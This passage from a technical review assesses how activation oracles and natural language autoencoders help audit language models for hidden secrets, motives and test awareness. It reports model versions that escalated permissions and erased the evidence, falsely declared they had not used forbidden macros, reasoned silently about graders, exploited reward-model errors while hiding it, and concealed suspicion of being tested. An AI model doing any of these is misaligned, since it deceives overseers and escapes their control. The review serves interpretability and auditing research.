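All these methods decode hidden states using a fixed formula, a list of features or the inspected model itself. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) instead trains a model to do the decoding. The procedure has four steps.

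1. Put an instruction in front of an ordinary message, for example to talk like a pirate.
2. Have a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction, such as a question about the assistant's tone.
3. Run the inspected model on the whole prompt and copy the hidden states of the message.
4. Insert them into a copy of the model, ask the question, and adjust the copy's weights to make the right answer more probable.

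In step 3, the decoder never receives the instruction. It has to detect traces of the instruction that attention has carried into the later tokens.

This training gives the decoder practice with inserted vectors, which Barez and colleagues warned are unfamiliar to an untrained decoder. *Activation Oracles* also rescales each vector before adding it to the placeholder's own hidden state:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

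where v is the hidden state to be read and h is the placeholder's hidden state after the second layer. The fraction keeps only the direction of v, and ‖h‖ gives it a length that the decoder is used to at that point. When the researchers overwrote h at that layer instead, as Pan and colleagues had done one layer earlier, the vectors at the placeholders became about 100,000 times longer during training.

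Training can also teach a decoder to guess. The GPT model writes the training answers from the text of the instruction, and nobody checks that the hidden states contain them, which may be why the abstract of the 2026 version of *LatentQA* calls the data "pseudo-labeled". Suppose that 60% of the questions about tone have the answer "formal". If a vector contains no information about tone, training rewards the decoder most for giving "formal" a probability of 0.6. If the decoder then gives its most likely answer, it writes "formal", and the auditor can't tell this guess from a reading of the vector.

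Bauer and colleagues suspect that LatentQA's questions encourage such guesses because the answers are often hard to retrieve from the hidden states. To replace this data, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. The questions had to be plausibly answerable from the first part's hidden states but not from its text. Replacing only the LatentQA data raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. They report that the improved decoders still hallucinate frequently.

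*Activation Oracles* kept the LatentQA data but made it a small part of a much larger mixture.

| Training task | Examples | What the decoder has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions, from LatentQA | 64,000 | A short answer, such as the assistant's tone |
| Classification, from seven datasets | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example on whether a statement is true |
| Word prediction | 600,000 | The text before or after the hidden states |

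The mixture helped because it was varied as well as large. The researchers compared two decoders for Qwen3 8B, each trained on 400,000 examples. Word prediction made up 60% of the examples for one decoder and none for the other. The decoder trained on word prediction did better on most tests. The drawback is that word prediction also teaches text inversion.

### Activation oracles on the three secrets

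The researchers trained their decoders only on hidden states from the original models, then applied them to the models with secrets. They used prompts that demanded the secret but got harmless replies, and asked the decoders one direct question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For the concealed instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. It identified the user's gender about 97% of the time, also better than the earlier methods. The question allowed only "Male" or "Female", so guessing would get 50%.

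The oracle matched or beat the best method that uses only the model's text on two of the three secrets. The exception must be the concealed instructions, where Cywiński and colleagues scored over 90% by writing the start of a reply or of the user's next message. An auditor could therefore have done nearly as well on gender without access to hidden states. That access was clearly needed only for the secret word, which the oracle got wrong almost four times out of five.

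The comparison on the secret word may also be uneven. Cywiński and colleagues averaged their results over three words, whereas *Activation Oracles* describes a set of 20 models. Some words are far easier to read than others, so if the oracle's 21% covers all 20 models, part of the gap could come from which words were tested.

Which tokens the decoder read also had a large effect. A decoder trained only on the LatentQA questions named the word 4.4% of the time when it read every token of the prompt. When it read only the token that opens the assistant's turn, it named the word 21.6% of the time, about as often as a decoder trained on the full mixture did when reading the whole prompt. The researchers acknowledge that such choices are hard to make in a real audit, where nobody knows the right answer.

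### Whether confidence matches accuracy

An auditor who can't check a decoder's answers needs another way to judge which ones to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested five ways in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*. They ran each of four decoders on every combination of 20 secret-word models, 100 prompts and three questions, which gave 6,000 samples per decoder.

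The hidden states came only from the end of the prompt, before the model had given any hints. Without them, a decoder's input would be the same for all 20 words, so the decoder could be right at most one time in 20. All four decoders did better than that, which is good evidence that they read something from the hidden states.

Confidence is well calibrated if the answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated

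calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The decoder for Gemma 2 assigned 100% confidence to practically every sample and was right 21.7% of the time, so its calibration error was 0.783. A decoder that always assigned 21.7% would have had zero error, but its confidence would not help pick out the right answers. The researchers therefore also reported AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

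| Inspected model | Correct, free answer | Correct, choosing from the 20 words | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement among 20 answers | AUROC, choosing from the 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

A decoder's stated confidence is useless for judging whether its answer is right, and for Qwen3.6 it was on average higher for wrong answers. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appears works much better. Scoring each of the 20 possible words directly gave the best results. Most wrong free answers were generic words like "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the right word. On those samples, direct scoring found the right word in a third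 to a half of cases, so the decoders had extracted information that was missing from their free answers.

A real auditor rarely has a list that is certain to include the secret. Torrielli and colleagues call auditing without such a list the hardest and most important case, and recommend checking the answers with the highest agreement or probability first. Bauer and colleagues filtered answers by agreement on the secret-word task, where their decoder was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left 19.4% of the items. Out of 1,000 items, the auditor would keep about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and lose roughly 280 other right answers. Checking agreement also won't reveal a decoder that makes the same guess every time, like the one that always answers "formal".

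The researchers also used the known secrets to set up three of the four decoders, choosing the layer to read by testing which gave the most right answers. For Qwen3.6, accuracy was 41% at three quarters of the model's depth and 6% at half depth, while for Gemma 2 the best layer was at a quarter of the model's depth. An auditor who picked the wrong layer could easily conclude that there was no secret.

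### Blind to the secret it trained with

As described earlier, Bersia and Gaintseva found that training a decoder on the model under suspicion can make the decoder worse at finding that model's secret. The secret words were "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". All the decoders trained on the same questions and texts, and differed only in which model supplied the hidden states.

| Source of the decoder's training data | Secret word named exactly |
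|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

Of the 59 points lost between the first and last rows, 23 came from training on any model with a secret and 36 from training on a model with the same secret. These figures are for models that gave hints freely and were trained only on the game. All the decoders did worse with models that learned to refuse, and the differences were smaller.

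The decoders are adapted copies of the ordinary Qwen3 8B, so they shouldn't have inherited the habit of avoiding the word. More likely, the model hiding "leaf" has a trace of the word in its hidden states whatever the text is about. This trace is present throughout the decoder's training, but the right answer never depends on it, so the decoder may learn to ignore it.

Further tests fit this explanation. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the decoder trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the decoder trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. Which secret is missed therefore depends on the decoder, not the model it reads. Undoing the decoder's training in layers 18 to 23 also restored much of the missing word's probability, more consistently than in any other range of layers. Bersia and Gaintseva don't claim to have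 identified the exact computation responsible, and they tested only one base model.

*Activation Oracles* avoided the problem because it trained its decoders on versions of the models from before the secrets were planted. A developer may not have an earlier version without the secret if the secret developed gradually or during pretraining. The risk should be greater for a goal that influences everything a model does than for knowledge of a weapon, which is probably active only when the subject comes up.

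### How far a planted word resembles the real thing

A secret word is much simpler than a dangerous procedure. It is a single common noun, so finding it is like finding the name of a weapon without any materials, amounts or steps. It also seems to leave an unusually persistent trace. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments, a probe identified a model's hidden word almost perfectly, even from replies to unrelated requests. They caution that the probe may have recognized the individual models, since it was trained on other replies from the same models. Knowledge learned from a few documents among billions would not leave even that kind of signature.

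Planted biographies are a closer match to dangerous knowledge, because each fact is relevant only when somebody asks about that person. *Activation Oracles* repeated Li and colleagues' experiment with shuffled attributes, giving the decoder hidden states from a prompt that contained only the person's name. On three open models, accuracy was about 5% for untrained decoders and about 14% for trained ones. It reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but the open models had not learned the facts reliably. They answered over 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing would get 50%.

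The hidden belief about gender resembles a motive more than the secret word does, because it shapes many of the model's answers without appearing in them. However, it has only two possible values, and the auditor knows what to ask. *Activation Oracles* describes a more open test on six models trained on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary conversations. The decoder read the difference between each model's hidden states and those of the original model on the same harmless prompt. An agent based on GPT-5 then used the decoder's descriptions and questioned both models to work out what the training had been about.

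The agent's hypotheses scored 2 out of 5 on average, the same as when it used an earlier interpretability method and slightly better than when it used neither. A score of 2 means the agent named the subject of the advice but didn't notice anything wrong with it. Only one of the six models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions at a notable rate (18%), so the others may have had no broader motive for the agent to find.

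*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) plants something closer to a belief that might arise in ordinary training. The model believes it is being tested but doesn't say so in its output. The researchers ask an oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, and compare the probabilities of the two answers. They name the options in both orders, in case the oracle favours the one named last. This is a careful way to test for a belief the auditor already suspects, but it can't reveal one that nobody thought to ask about.

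*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested oracles on the behaviour of a post-trained assistant, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Changing the oracle's training data raised its AUROC for reward hacking from 0.808 to 0.950 but lowered it on all four other tests, in one case from 0.856 to 0.712. An oracle's failure to detect a behaviour may therefore reflect its training data more than what the model contains.

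Cywiński and colleagues expect secrets that arise more naturally to be harder to find, because training in several stages may spread them more widely through a model. The Chinese models that avoid political subjects offer a partial test, since their factual knowledge was not planted for an experiment and researchers know the correct answers. As described earlier, an oracle revealed the censored facts more readily when it received no hidden states.

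## Use in audits before release

Before releasing a new model, some developers read its hidden states for signs of behaviour that its text might not reveal, though they have no planted secret to check the results against. One reason Anthropic gives, in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a report on the model's abilities and risks), is that the model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. An auditor who reads only such a model's text could easily miss this kind of behaviour.

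In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an answer. It also used natural language autoencoders in that audit and with two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8.

### Rebuilding a hidden state from words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built both halves of the autoencoder from copies of the inspected model. The describing model puts a hidden state into words, and the rebuilding model has to recover the vector from those words alone. Training adjusts both to reduce the rebuilding error,

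L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original hidden state and ĥ the rebuilt one. The rebuilding model learns by ordinary regression, with h as its target. The describing model learns by reinforcement learning and earns a higher reward the closer ĥ comes to h.

Activation oracles learn largely from questions with known answers. An autoencoder can learn from any text, and an auditor can read its descriptions without first thinking of a question. This helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6, discussed earlier, answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. But Opus 4.8 could later guess the explanation without the descriptions.

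The describing model wrote nonsense without initial training, so the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each hidden state. A penalty for straying from the resulting style then kept the descriptions readable. Without it, the two models could have reduced the rebuilding error by using a private code. They seem not to have developed one, since translating the descriptions into French or paraphrasing them made the rebuilt vectors only slightly worse.

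The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (rebuilding error / error from always guessing the average hidden state)

If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the autoencoder gives an error of 0.3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders started at an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8. The part they did not reconstruct could still include whatever an auditor is looking for.

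### Why a good score does not make a description true

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post for general readers, counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The score compares the reconstructed vector with the original and does not check the description against the facts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) illustrates the problem with a two-part description of a hidden state. In the first part, the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and in the second, the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be enough for the rebuilding model to reconstruct it, while the second adds a purpose. Replacing that purpose with a false one, such as estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new words changed the rebuilt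 vector.

Denamganaï used a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B to measure how far changes to a description move the rebuilt vector. Before any changes, the rebuilt vectors already differed from the originals by about 22 degrees. The table shows how much each change added to that error.

| Change to the description | Added error |
|---|---|
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05° |
| One claim made false, almost all the wording kept | 0.06° |
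| Light paraphrase, every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Description of a different conversation | 23.86° |

A faithful description in new words scored lower than a false one that kept nearly all the original wording. In one example, changing "trademark" to "copyright" misstated what the user had asked about, but such a small change hardly affects the score. This explains why, as reported earlier, the autoencoder always distinguished one conversation from another but could barely distinguish a description from a version with one claim altered.

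In that experiment, Denamganaï had to assume that the autoencoder's original description was true, although such descriptions often contain mistakes. If a claim was already false before it was altered, there was no true version to prefer, and such cases could explain some of the near-chance result.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment by Zhang and Turner that Denamganaï cites. They prepared one autoencoder with plausible descriptions and another with implausible ones, then trained both on rebuilding. The two autoencoders reached almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible, down from 21% before the training on rebuilding, and only 0.7% of the second's. Nobody seems to have validated the judge, but a tenfold difference in plausibility at nearly equal FVE is hard to reconcile with the idea that good rebuilding requires true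 descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the method's descriptions often made false claims about the text, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting a true claim damaged the rebuilt vector more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes, because broad claims were right more often than details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention.

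These checks test claims about the text, which an auditor can read, and do not measure how often the descriptions are right about what a model intends.

### Reasoning about a grader

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) summarises a case from the training of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's researchers found transcripts in which the descriptions showed the model apparently reasoning about a grader, the program or model that scores its work. The prompt had not mentioned grading, and the model did not acknowledge this reasoning in its output.

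No grader appeared in the text, so the describing model can't have copied it, but it may have guessed. A describing model that starts as a copy of Claude could have learned that certain kinds of tasks come with graders, and could mention one whenever a transcript looks like a training exercise. A researcher could check this by counting how often graders are mentioned in descriptions of real users' similar tasks. If the mentions were as frequent there, they would be weak evidence about the training runs.

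Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a related case from the audit of Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The descriptions mentioned a presumed grader and characterized the line as a way to mislead that grader.

Anybody who compared the script with the instructions could have found the false declaration. The descriptions added only its intended audience. This could matter a great deal, because a model that deceives graders may behave differently when it thinks nobody is scoring it. To test this, a researcher could run the task again twice, telling the model once that an automatic check will follow and once that none will. If the false declaration appeared mainly in the first condition, the description would have been right about the intended audience, which the transcript did not establish.

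Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a causal test of descriptions about rewards, although in an artificial setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that contained a formula rewarding even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. The researchers then took the description of one hidden state in the system prompt and changed its statements that even numbers were rewarded into statements that they were penalized. They had the rebuilding model turn both versions into vectors and added the difference to the original run:

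Δ = ĥ(edited description) − ĥ(original description)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. After this edit, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector added. The edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, so the result is good evidence that descriptions can identify information the model uses.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice but question whether it was a belief about rewards. Adding the vector might have the same effect as telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalized, and the original state might only have represented the instructions. The experiment was also fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the researchers report that the behaviour does not appear to replicate on the public version of the model.

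### A clean-up described as avoiding detection

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain permissions it did not have, then removed the evidence. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the descriptions characterized the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection and parts of the workaround as deliberately made to look innocuous. Anthropic's system card for the model lists two cases under "covering up wrongdoing", one about a permissions workaround and the other about access to a ground-truth answer.

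The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces an account of several episodes in which earlier versions of the model acted deceptively. The auditors found that features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. The account concludes that these versions were aware their actions were deceptive, even where their text left this ambiguous.

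The active features make it less likely that the describing model invented the theme of concealment, since a feature detector can't invent one. But both methods read the same model's internal states, and both could respond to the subject of the text. Denamganaï cites research in which probes meant to detect only deception itself partly responded to scenarios about deception. When a model is deleting traces, its context also contains plenty of text about deleting them. The features therefore support the claim that the model represented concealment, but it would take further evidence to show that it was aware of deceiving anyone.

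Repeated descriptions provide little of that evidence. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card, the describing model was an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and the auditors treated a concept as solidly supported if the descriptions mentioned it consistently across positions. But neighbouring hidden states share much of their content, and the same model describes them all. If it tends to interpret deletions as concealment, it will tend to do so at every position.

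A capable model given only the transcript would probably also have classified the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. The behaviour was alarming by itself. The auditors needed to distinguish concealment from tidiness, which a behavioural test could do more directly than the hidden states. They could repeat the task in an environment where the model is told that a separate log keeps a permanent record. Concealment would be a less likely explanation if the model still deleted the same files, and a more likely one if it deleted only incriminating files and left other clutter behind.

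These findings also apply mainly to versions that Anthropic did not release. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that nearly all the severe incidents occurred in earlier internal versions. Anthropic called the final model "greatly improved" but added that reckless and deceptive behaviour did not appear to be completely absent.

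### Suspicion of being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use, so auditors want to know about suspicions it doesn't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such suspicions in Opus 4.6 by describing the hidden states at 50 random tokens of each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing suspicion if a grader found it in any of the 50 descriptions. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

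By this measure, the model showed suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, it never expressed suspicion in its text. For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic staff using Claude for programming, both of which were about designing evaluations.

The researchers treat that 4% as an approximate noise floor. But with only 50 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% in an evaluation is not clearly higher than the rate in ordinary use.

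They then varied how likely the model should be to suspect a test. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic lowered the measured suspicion or left it unchanged. Adding a vector representing being tested raised it, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Šekrst and Geld object that a state could respond to these changes in the same way by tracking the artificial style of a prompt, without being a belief about testing. Another problem is that the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one they then described, so the describing model may simply have read the added vector.

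Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against interpreting these percentages as the strength of a model's belief and recommend using them only to compare evaluations or conditions. The same caution should apply to a figure from the Mythos Preview system card, quoted on the wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview*. In one set of tests, about 29% of transcripts showed the model silently considering whether it was being tested.

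### An audit with a planted objective

The same researchers tested whether autoencoders help with a whole investigation. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in a reward model (the model that scores answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such errors. For instance, the model had learned to add chocolate to recipes because the study listed this as something reward models score highly.

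An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors. With an autoencoder, the agent could succeed without access to the training data, which it had not reliably done with earlier tools. The autoencoder also raised its success rate when it could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, did not reliably help. When the agent could search only the pretraining documents, which included those about the invented study, it did well without the autoencoder, and adding it did not help.

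The autoencoder began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. The descriptions that mention the study may come from those weights rather than from the hidden states, as the lists of weapon materials may have done in SelfIE. This hardly matters for the audit, because the knowledge in the autoencoder's weights must have come from the original model. To learn whether the model was using that knowledge when it added the chocolate, a researcher would have to give the same autoencoder hidden states from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still mentioned the study.

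Success also depended on the layer. Autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model revealed its particular habits, such as the one involving chocolate, but not the reward model behind them. An auditor who had chosen that layer would have missed the objective.

### Tests built for auditing

Bazzani and Mossing used Qwen3 8B to test how well autoencoders perform several auditing tasks with known answers. Mossing works at Anthropic and co-wrote the original paper on the method, which makes their negative results especially credible.

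In their first test, Qwen had to infer the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book, or the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. It was given either the text itself or descriptions of hidden states at four to eight points in the text. The researchers removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer, which left 901 blog posts, 996 book excerpts and 849 essays. They tried 32 wordings of the question, and for almost all of them Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text. Most earlier comparisons with text had not shown such an advantage.

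The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen had represented but could not readily report. They might not have helped an auditor, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The descriptions' advantage over the ordinary Qwen might also come from training the describing model to put such impressions into words. A fairer comparison would use a copy of Qwen trained to describe the text in the same way.

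The second test is closer to what an auditor usually wants to know. Qwen answered 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If Qwen answered the last question incorrectly, the square might have misled it, or it might have made the same mistake anyway. Bazzani and Mossing determined which by asking the question again without the square. They collected 438 cases of each type. They then had Opus judge whether the square had influenced the answer, based on a description of the hidden state at the last square.

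Performance on this test rose during the first 100 training steps, and nothing the researchers tried afterwards changed it. They suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. This fits Karvonen and colleagues' earlier finding that descriptions did not help predict the effects of editing a prompt.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false claims. After the usual 500 steps, they trained the autoencoder for 50 more with an additional reward,

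added reward = 0.0213 × (s − 5) / 4

where s is a score from 1 to 9 that Opus gave for accuracy. This substantially raised the share of correct claims about the text, at the cost of making the autoencoder less sensitive to concepts that the researchers injected into the hidden states. When they had applied a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary autoencoder wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the one with constant supervision referred to a "likely university setting". The shorter version mostly avoided this, with a vagueness score of 3.6 compared with 3.2 before it.

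The added reward partly answers the objection that training never penalizes a false claim, but only for claims Opus could check. Opus compared the descriptions with the text and several possible continuations, and was told not to reward or penalize claims about the model's inner state. An autoencoder trained this way should make fewer mistakes about the document, but its claims about motives would still be unchecked. An auditor might trust those claims more because the rest of the description had become more reliable.

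Longer training did not help on every task either. Across 12 training runs, all the scores improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the autoencoders kept getting better at rebuilding hidden states and, for most of the training, at revealing secret words. But they got worse at revealing the historical period of books and the methods Qwen used to solve mathematics problems without writing out the steps. The autoencoder with the lowest rebuilding error may therefore not be the best one for a given audit.

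One reason may be that copying the text is a good way to rebuild a hidden state. When Bazzani and Mossing gave an autoencoder the hidden states of 12 consecutive tokens, its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A rebuilding model that received only the last 12 tokens, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the autoencoder reached about 0.8.

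### What an audit needs

An auditor needs to know how often the tool is wrong, and the rate has to apply to the decision the auditor makes. Bazzani and Mossing built tasks that Qwen could not complete and kept those in which it invented a result without admitting it. Their judge wrongly found signs of fabrication in about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts. That is a low rate for a single description. If an auditor reads 50 descriptions per transcript and one is enough to flag it, the chance of flagging an honest transcript is

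1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

if the errors are independent. The auditor should therefore measure false alarms on whole transcripts, with the same number of descriptions and the same judge as in the real audit. Misses need a rate as well, which requires models with known hidden behaviour. Šekrst and Geld propose publishing the rate of false claims about the text and treating it as a lower bound on the rate for claims about the model's processing. Nobody has shown that the second rate is at least as high, but it's a sensible default for a cautious auditor.

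The judges also need checking. Opus often judges descriptions written by other language models, including Claude models. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, an outside critique, warns that the evaluators in that audit came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A sample of human judgements would help, and so would a judge from another developer.

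A text-only baseline shows what the hidden states contribute. For the clean-up, the baseline would be a model that reads the transcript up to the same token, without access to the hidden states, and explains what the inspected model was doing. Denamganaï shows that a monitor with both the transcript and the hidden states can beat a transcript reader only on claims that the transcript leaves open. An auditor might therefore gain a lot from a description of why a file was deleted, but gains little from being told of a deletion the transcript already shows. The baseline should also include ordinary questioning of the inspected model. On AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours that Denamganaï cites, tools that used only the models' outputs did better than tools that read hidden states.

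An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so describing every token of a 100,000-token transcript would take 50 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Sampling takes less computation but misses short passages. If a model's suspicion occupies 20 tokens of a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens has only an 18% chance of including any of them. The researchers had this problem in a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail. The model expressed suspicion in its text more often than it appeared in the sampled descriptions, and it was missing even from descriptions of tokens right beside those passages.

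A cheaper way to cover a transcript is to describe the average of several hidden states:

h̄ = (1/w) Σ h / ‖h‖

where the sum covers w consecutive tokens. With w = 64, the long transcript needs about 1,560 descriptions, or some 780,000 tokens of output. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging helped reveal fabrications until the window became wider than the fabricated passage, because traces of the invention were present throughout it. For secret words, which showed mainly at the start of the assistant's turn, every increase in width made detection worse. Training on averaged states reduced the loss at wide windows. An auditor who doesn't know how long the relevant passage is should use several widths and measure the error rate for each.

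Even an accurate description doesn't establish what caused the behaviour, so an audit also needs a behavioural or causal test. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the part of a description that attributes a purpose and checking whether the rebuilt vector changes. If it doesn't, the rebuilding score doesn't support that part. If it does, the auditor can add the difference to the original run, as in the experiment with even numbers, and compare the effect with that of a random vector. In the clean-up example, the auditor would change hiding evidence to tidying up in the description. If the model then deleted fewer incriminating files but did its ordinary tidying as before, that would support the original description.

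They also argue that the advice to verify descriptions by other means fails in the cases that matter most, because nobody can observe whether a released model suspects a test or has a hidden goal. Nobody can observe the belief itself, but it should still affect behaviour. If a model acts the same way whether or not it has reason to suspect a test, an unexpressed suspicion matters less to the auditor, even if the descriptions mention it constantly.

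### Leads and evidence of safety

Descriptions can be useful as leads even if they are often wrong. In another case from the Opus 4.6 audit, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then confirmed this with an attribution graph, and would only have lost some time if the lead had been false.

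Using a lack of worrying descriptions as evidence of safety is much more demanding, because the tool must rarely miss anything. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model conceals a certain behaviour, and the tool falsely flags 4% of harmless models. The table uses invented detection rates to show how the auditor's estimate should change.

| Share of concealing models the tool flags | Chance of concealment after a flag | Chance of concealment after no flag |
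|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 73% | 0.6% |

The weaker tool is well worth using to find leads, since a flag raises the chance from 10% to 45%. If it flags nothing, the chance falls only to 7.5%, which should hardly affect a decision to release the model. An auditor who doesn't know the detection rate can't tell which row applies.

A tool's record on planted behaviour may overstate that rate. Bersia and Gaintseva found that training on a model with a secret made some activation oracles worse at reading it. An autoencoder that starts as a copy of the inspected model might develop a similar problem, although the one for Haiku 3.5 evidently did not.

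In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's overall assessment of that model's alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The descriptions of an unmentioned grader are a reason to investigate how the model behaves when it expects no grading. Finding no such descriptions would have been little reason to lower the estimate of risk.
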